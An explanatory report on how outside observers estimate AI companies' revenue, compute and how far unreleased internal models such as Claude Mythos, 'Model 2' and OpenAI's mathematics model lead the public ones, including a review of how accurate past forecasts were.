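FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicted when Anthropic would price its shares, but is not known to have published an estimate of first-half revenue before the filing. In August its central date was 26 October, more than three weeks too early. By mid-October it had moved to 24 November, and it kept that date after the public filing later that month, noting that comparable companies had taken a median of 27.5 days from filing to pricing.

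FutureSearch's main forecast, of Anthropic's run rate in May 2027, is still unresolved. Its central figure rose from $93 billion in June to $140 billion in August, then fell to $112 billion in October and rose to $128 billion in November. These revisions reflect real news, but they also show how much a forecast can depend on when it is quoted.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Zitron published the figures, and the Financial Times verified them.

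Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* lists OpenAI's annualized revenue as $13 billion in August 2025, up from $5 billion at the start of the year. The August figure is close to the actual annual total, but the two aren't directly comparable because it was a rate at one moment and revenue was growing fast. If growth had continued at the same pace, the run-rate formula gives about $12 billion for the year, which is too low by a factor of 1.1, a slight underestimate like the one for Anthropic. Part of the error may come from the formula, since OpenAI's actual growth may not have been steady.

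The accounts are less useful for checking compute estimates. Epoch AI's spending method used a reported figure of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill. The leaked accounts show that OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier. The two figures are close, but OpenAI also bought from other suppliers, and some of what it paid Microsoft may have been for things other than computing.

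### Staff counts and job advertisements

No known test compares outside estimates of staff numbers with company filings. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* mentions Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's estimates of how many people work at leading developers. A fair test would take a count made from public profiles before a company filed and compare it with the headcount the company disclosed for the same date.

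A staff count based on public profiles would probably miss employees who don't have one and include former employees who haven't updated theirs. It might also include contractors who name the company as their employer. These errors can offset each other, so an accurate total might be partly luck. Reported headcounts are not a reliable check either, because Epoch AI warns that they may be months old when published. If a company doubles its staff in a year, a six-month-old count is too low by a factor of about 1.4.

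Job advertisements are even harder to convert into a headcount, because a company can hire several people through one advertisement or nobody at all. They are better evidence of what a company wants to do. OpenAI's recruitment of Noam Brown pointed outsiders toward its work on reasoning, although many guessed the wrong method.

### Sites that nobody has to disclose

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei is not known to have published a figure that could confirm or refute this.

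The broad conclusion is more reliable than the exact percentage. Even if the true figure were three times Epoch AI's, Horinger would have only about a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2. But one site is weak evidence of China's total capacity, and companies can fill a large building slowly or leave part of it empty. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and images of Inner Mongolia would not show those.

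Finding a hidden site is harder than measuring a known one, and Koopmanschap and Barten's proposals for doing so remain mostly untested. The Anthropic case gives only limited encouragement, because so much of the evidence came from suppliers and investors that had to report to American regulators. Anthropic also wanted investors to know how fast it was growing. A secret military project would have no reason to issue press releases and might buy through front companies.

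A government could test the proposals without waiting for a real violation. It could ask several data center operators for confidential lists of their sites, then count how many of those sites analysts found and how many ordinary buildings they wrongly suspected. The second number matters because inspectors would have to visit every suspected site. The trial would be easier than a real search unless the operators also tried to hide their sites.

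### What spending says about the models

Outsiders could not identify the company with the best model from computing capacity alone, even with better estimates. Epoch AI estimated that Meta owned 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. But Meta used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for its users, and Epoch AI cautioned that the developers with the most compute did not necessarily lead in quality. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models but later rented it to a competitor.

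Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, yet by April 2026 its revenue run rate was higher. This suggests that the gap between the two companies' models was much smaller than the gap in their spending. But revenue, like spending, is not a measure of capability, since it also depends on prices, sales staff and whether a company has enough chips to serve its customers.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill rose by 77%, partly because it was paying more for short-term capacity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the practical quality of the company's models had gone through a "rough patch" compared with its rivals' models during the same period. That is one writer's judgment, and some of the new capacity may have gone to serving customers or to training models the company had not yet released.

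## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

An AI company's newest models are usually better than the ones it sells. The internal lead is how far a developer's best unreleased model is ahead of the best public one, measured in months or in test scores. Outsiders can't query the unreleased model and can infer little about it from spending and revenue, so many have relied on a rule of thumb that public models are about three to six months behind.

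### The three-to-six-month rule

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, guessed that public models would probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months. Others assumed a lag of six months. Two older cases seemed to support these estimates. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and ten months passed between the first reports of Q* and the release of o1. The second case is weaker because the reports described an early project, not a finished model.

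Some well-informed people thought the lead was smaller. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, a company privately uses a powerful coding model to speed up its own research. In a comment on one of the project's February 2026 posts, a reader argued that consumers now got the best coding models only about a month after the companies did. One of the scenario's creators agreed. The reader's evidence was thin. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 less than two and a half months apart, and the reader assumed that 4.6 had not existed when 4.5 came out.

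In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guessed that working inside a leading AI company was about as informative as seeing public news and rumours 2.5 months early. Company staff they had asked gave similar answers. Their figure covers safety methods and technical secrets as well as models.

In November 2026, Mills reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones.

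### Release delays and capability gaps

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a lead in time differs from a lead in ability. A release delay is the time between a company having a working model and the public being able to use it. A capability gap is the difference in what the two can do on a given date. If progress is steady, the two are related:

capability gap = delay × rate of progress

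Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed public models on its general index of capability. At that rate of 2 points a month, a three-month delay in release would mean a 6-point gap. If progress became twice as fast, the same delay would mean a 12-point gap. Progress can also come in jumps, as when AlphaGo gained 595 rating points in the five months between its matches.

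*Model access for third-parties* illustrates the effect with the AI Futures Project's projections of how many times faster AI might make software research.

| Projected date | With the newest model | With one 3 months old | With one 6 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

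A three-month delay leaves outsiders working 1.4 times more slowly than insiders in the first row and 20 times more slowly in the last. These numbers depend on a forecast of rapidly accelerating progress, and according to the essay, they probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who would often do other kinds of work. But they show why someone could expect delays to stay the same and still worry about a much larger lead.

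### The 2025 Olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) noted that this model would not be released for months. OpenAI released GPT-5, a different model, a few weeks after the announcement, so anyone who took GPT-5 as the limit of the company's mathematical ability would have underestimated it.

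DeepSeek seems to have closed the gap between unreleased and public models. On 28 November, a headline in Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, called DeepSeek's new model the first at Olympiad gold level, presumably meaning the first that people could use. The headline appears beside a later Yicai report on OpenAI, *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026).

By that measure the lead was about four months, in the middle of the usual range. The measure is rough because the 2025 problems and their solutions were public by November and may have been in a later model's training text. It also covers only competition mathematics. An experimental model can be excellent at proofs and still be less useful than GPT-5 for everyday work, so its score doesn't show that OpenAI was four months ahead in general.

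Forecasters surveyed by the website AI Digest had expected fast progress in mathematics that year, and their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard problems, was almost exactly right. But the survey had no question about the Olympiad or about what companies would achieve in private.

### Claude Mythos from leak to general release

Outsiders learned that Anthropic had a stronger model when news of Claude Mythos leaked early in 2026. They got much better evidence on 7 April, when Anthropic published a detailed report of test results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected organisations that defend important software.

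Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as "several release cycles big". If "several" means three, and a cycle took about as long as the gap between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that is about seven months of ordinary progress. Yet Buck and Anders say that Anthropic had been using the model internally for only about a month when it published the results. An outsider who multiplied the exact delay by the recent rate of progress would therefore have greatly underestimated Mythos.

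The delay may have been slightly longer than a month. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic probably broke its own rules on how soon it must report on such a model, including one with a 30-day limit. It also notes that a few outside customers had access before the announcement.

The general public waited longer. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, with added safeguards. It then suspended access, and in late June *Model access for third-parties* still described the strongest models as unavailable to the public "at any price". Anthropic later restored access, so apart from the brief period before the suspension, the public got this level of capability nearly four months or more after Anthropic's staff did. The rule of thumb was reasonably accurate for access,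 but readers of the April report knew roughly what the model could do long before they could use it.

The release of Fable 5 didn't close the gap in every subject. Its safeguards sent the cybersecurity questions they detected, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The difference was small for a typical customer, but a biologist might still have been using the previous generation of model.

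### Model 2

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, which it called "Model 2", for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described the model as a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller one than the jump to Mythos.

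Mowshowitz gives two measurements from the report. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he considered about a month of progress. At that rate, a lead of three to six months would have been 4.5 to 9 points. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored 50.3%. The second lead looks much larger, but it is hard to convert into months because scores on this test don't rise steadily from one model to the next. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5.

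Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did not bother to train Model 2 in many general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a company doesn't need its research model to make animated videos or design slides, so it can leave that training until it prepares a model for customers. An unreleased model may therefore be far ahead of public ones at research but no better at office work, and a single figure for the internal lead hides this difference.

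Anthropic had trouble measuring Model 2 as well. It said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Some uncertainty about unreleased models would remain even if companies disclosed every score.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in summer 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Soon after releasing Astra, it announced a stronger model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that solutions to the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the internal model as "significantly more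 capable than GPT-6 Astra".

OpenAI's new release, Astra, had thus matched its best model for a few days at most. Yicai reports the only published comparison of the two, on a selection of open mathematical problems. The internal model solved up to nearly 48% of them, almost three times Astra's best result, which implies that Astra solved about 16%. OpenAI presented the comparison, and a different selection of problems might have given a different ratio.

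The Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear measure of the lead because OpenAI also used an enormous amount of computing. Quanta Magazine reports that it used 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working by themselves. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

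The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were also getting close with weaker tools. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mainly with the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Their work suggests that experts with public models were not as far behind as OpenAI's 88 hours might imply, though Alpöge works for Anthropic and may have had access to unreleased versions of Claude.

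OpenAI started its attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of open questions. Such rumours help by showing which problems may be within reach, much as CASP14 helped David Baker's group build RoseTTAFold. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data, but OpenAI did not answer the question about training. The proof is correct either way, but if the drafts influenced the model, the result would exaggerate how far it was ahead of public ones.

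Anthropic's unreleased research model also produced public evidence of its ability before its most famous result. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. According to Yang (2026), in DoNews' *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题*, Anthropic announced in August that the model had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In November Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the whole hypothesis. Outsiders could tell in August that Anthropic had an exceptional mathematical model, but they could not have extrapolated from 67.2% to a full proof, because proving that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line doesn't establish that they all do.

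Proofs of this kind are unusually good evidence because anyone with the right software can check them without trusting the company. They establish a minimum for what the model can achieve with expert guidance and plenty of computing. Like other demonstrations, however, they do not show how often the model fails. OpenAI's agents, for example, had also attempted every other open Millennium problem.

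Mills's report appeared four days after the Riemann proof and relied on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The report gives no scores or dates from which to calculate a lead in months, and its sources are not independent, because colleagues at the two companies hear the same demonstrations and rumours. The mathematical results support what the sources said about mathematics. Their claims about cybersecurity, science and AI research are plausible, but nobody can check them until the companies publish results or release the models.

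### Reasons to boast and reasons to conceal

A company may exaggerate its unreleased work to attract investors, customers and recruits. In early September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been OpenAI's "biggest competitive advantage" before it became generally available. In the same post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he added that productivity had risen so much that the company would ship some products about six months early. He may well have been right, but OpenAI had just begun selling Astra, and the post was good advertising. Shipping products six months early also wouldn't mean that the model was six months ahead of public ones.

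First announcements tend to claim more than later evidence supports. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI made a narrower claim in its published write-up than it had on a press call. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of about 24% for o3, then unreleased. The highest score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was 18.7%. Different test conditions may explain the gap, but outsiders who relied on OpenAI's figure started from a number about 1.3 times as high as Epoch AI's.

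Companies also have reasons to say too little. They don't want to help rivals or alarm governments, and an announcement may lead customers to wait for the next model. Still, they sometimes disclose more than they have to. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic revealed much in its August report that it was not obliged to.

Employees' remarks should be read with similar care. Buck and Anders write that the researchers they know through AI safety work usually tell them only what their employers would approve of. Someone who fears a model and speaks about it anonymously may choose its most frightening results. Employees also know little about other companies and can be surprised even by their own. According to Buck and Anders, the people who worked on ChatGPT did not foresee its success.

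### How well forecasters predicted 2025

Outsiders who have no information about a hidden model can estimate its capabilities by extrapolating from public models and adding an assumed lead. The extrapolation step has a fairly good record. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest invited readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers from the 421 people who took part. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of the public.

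| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
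| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exact for two of the five tests, too high for SWE-Bench Verified, and too low for OSWorld and especially Cybench, a hacking test. Some forecasters had thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but in this case they overestimated the companies' desire to conceal.

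The forecasters' largest error about the industry was on revenue, which they underestimated by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that total, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have reached only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. A single event can't show that 30% was a bad estimate, but Epoch AI thinks they underrated how much models could help non-experts. They overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about 3.

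Many participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, the ranges contained it about 77% of the time on average. That is good calibration overall, but the rate varied from 87% for SWE-Bench Verified to 58% for revenue.

Forecasts for FrontierMath show how much one disclosure can improve an extrapolation. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3's results and about 10% too high afterwards. OpenAI had already made an advance in private that the public trend did not reflect.

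In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, a development that the scenario expected after a year would take about 18 months. The scenario had overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers' work. One of its creators explained that their starting estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that they had made it before a study by the evaluation group METR found less benefit than they had assumed. Revenue grew faster than predicted, and the top American companies were zero to two months apart instead of the three to nine months in the scenario.

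The 65% figure doesn't describe forecasters in general, since the AI Digest median did much better on test scores. Both exercises mostly measured public models, so they can show how well someone would have predicted the next release, but not whether they would have known what a company already had. An outsider who knew the public trend perfectly, but was unsure whether the lead was one month or six, could still only estimate that the unreleased model was 2 to 12 points above the best public one on Epoch AI's index.

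### Whether outsiders can keep up

Buck and Anders make a good case that outsiders were not far behind in the spring of 2026. Competition pushed companies to release models soon after training them. Open-weight models were close enough to closed ones that outsiders could learn much from them about how developers train closed models. The secrets that mattered most, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1, eventually became public. Even for Mythos, which few people could use, outsiders had test results about a month after Anthropic's staff began working with it.

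Buck and Anders expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and to grow later if one company gained a clear lead by using AI to speed up its own research. The near-term prediction now looks doubtful. Within months, Anthropic had decided to keep Model 2 internal, OpenAI had delayed Astra, and both had announced results from models that outsiders couldn't test. The companies may have had stronger safety reasons for these delays than Buck and Anders anticipated, so the delays alone don't show that either company had pulled ahead.

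Acharya and Delaney argued in August 2025 that the most important systems could become invisible. They reasoned that a company with an AI that can do research has little reason to sell it to rivals. They overstated the problem at the time if the AI Futures Project was right that coding models reached the public after about a month. But their warning that some important systems might never be released was a good forecast of Model 2.

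Outsiders learned almost everything they knew about Model 2 from Anthropic. They had not discovered or measured it themselves, and a vaguer report could have left them unaware of it. Acharya and Delaney wanted the US government to require companies to disclose more about their best internal systems. Buck and Anders mentioned a California law that already requires quarterly reports on the risks of internally used models, but these go to a state emergency office.

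Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that companies not use a model to build its successor until that model has been public for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then test the model before it helped to create a better one. The rule would not limit how far unreleased models could be ahead of public ones, because a company could still train a stronger model during those 90 days and use it internally for other work.
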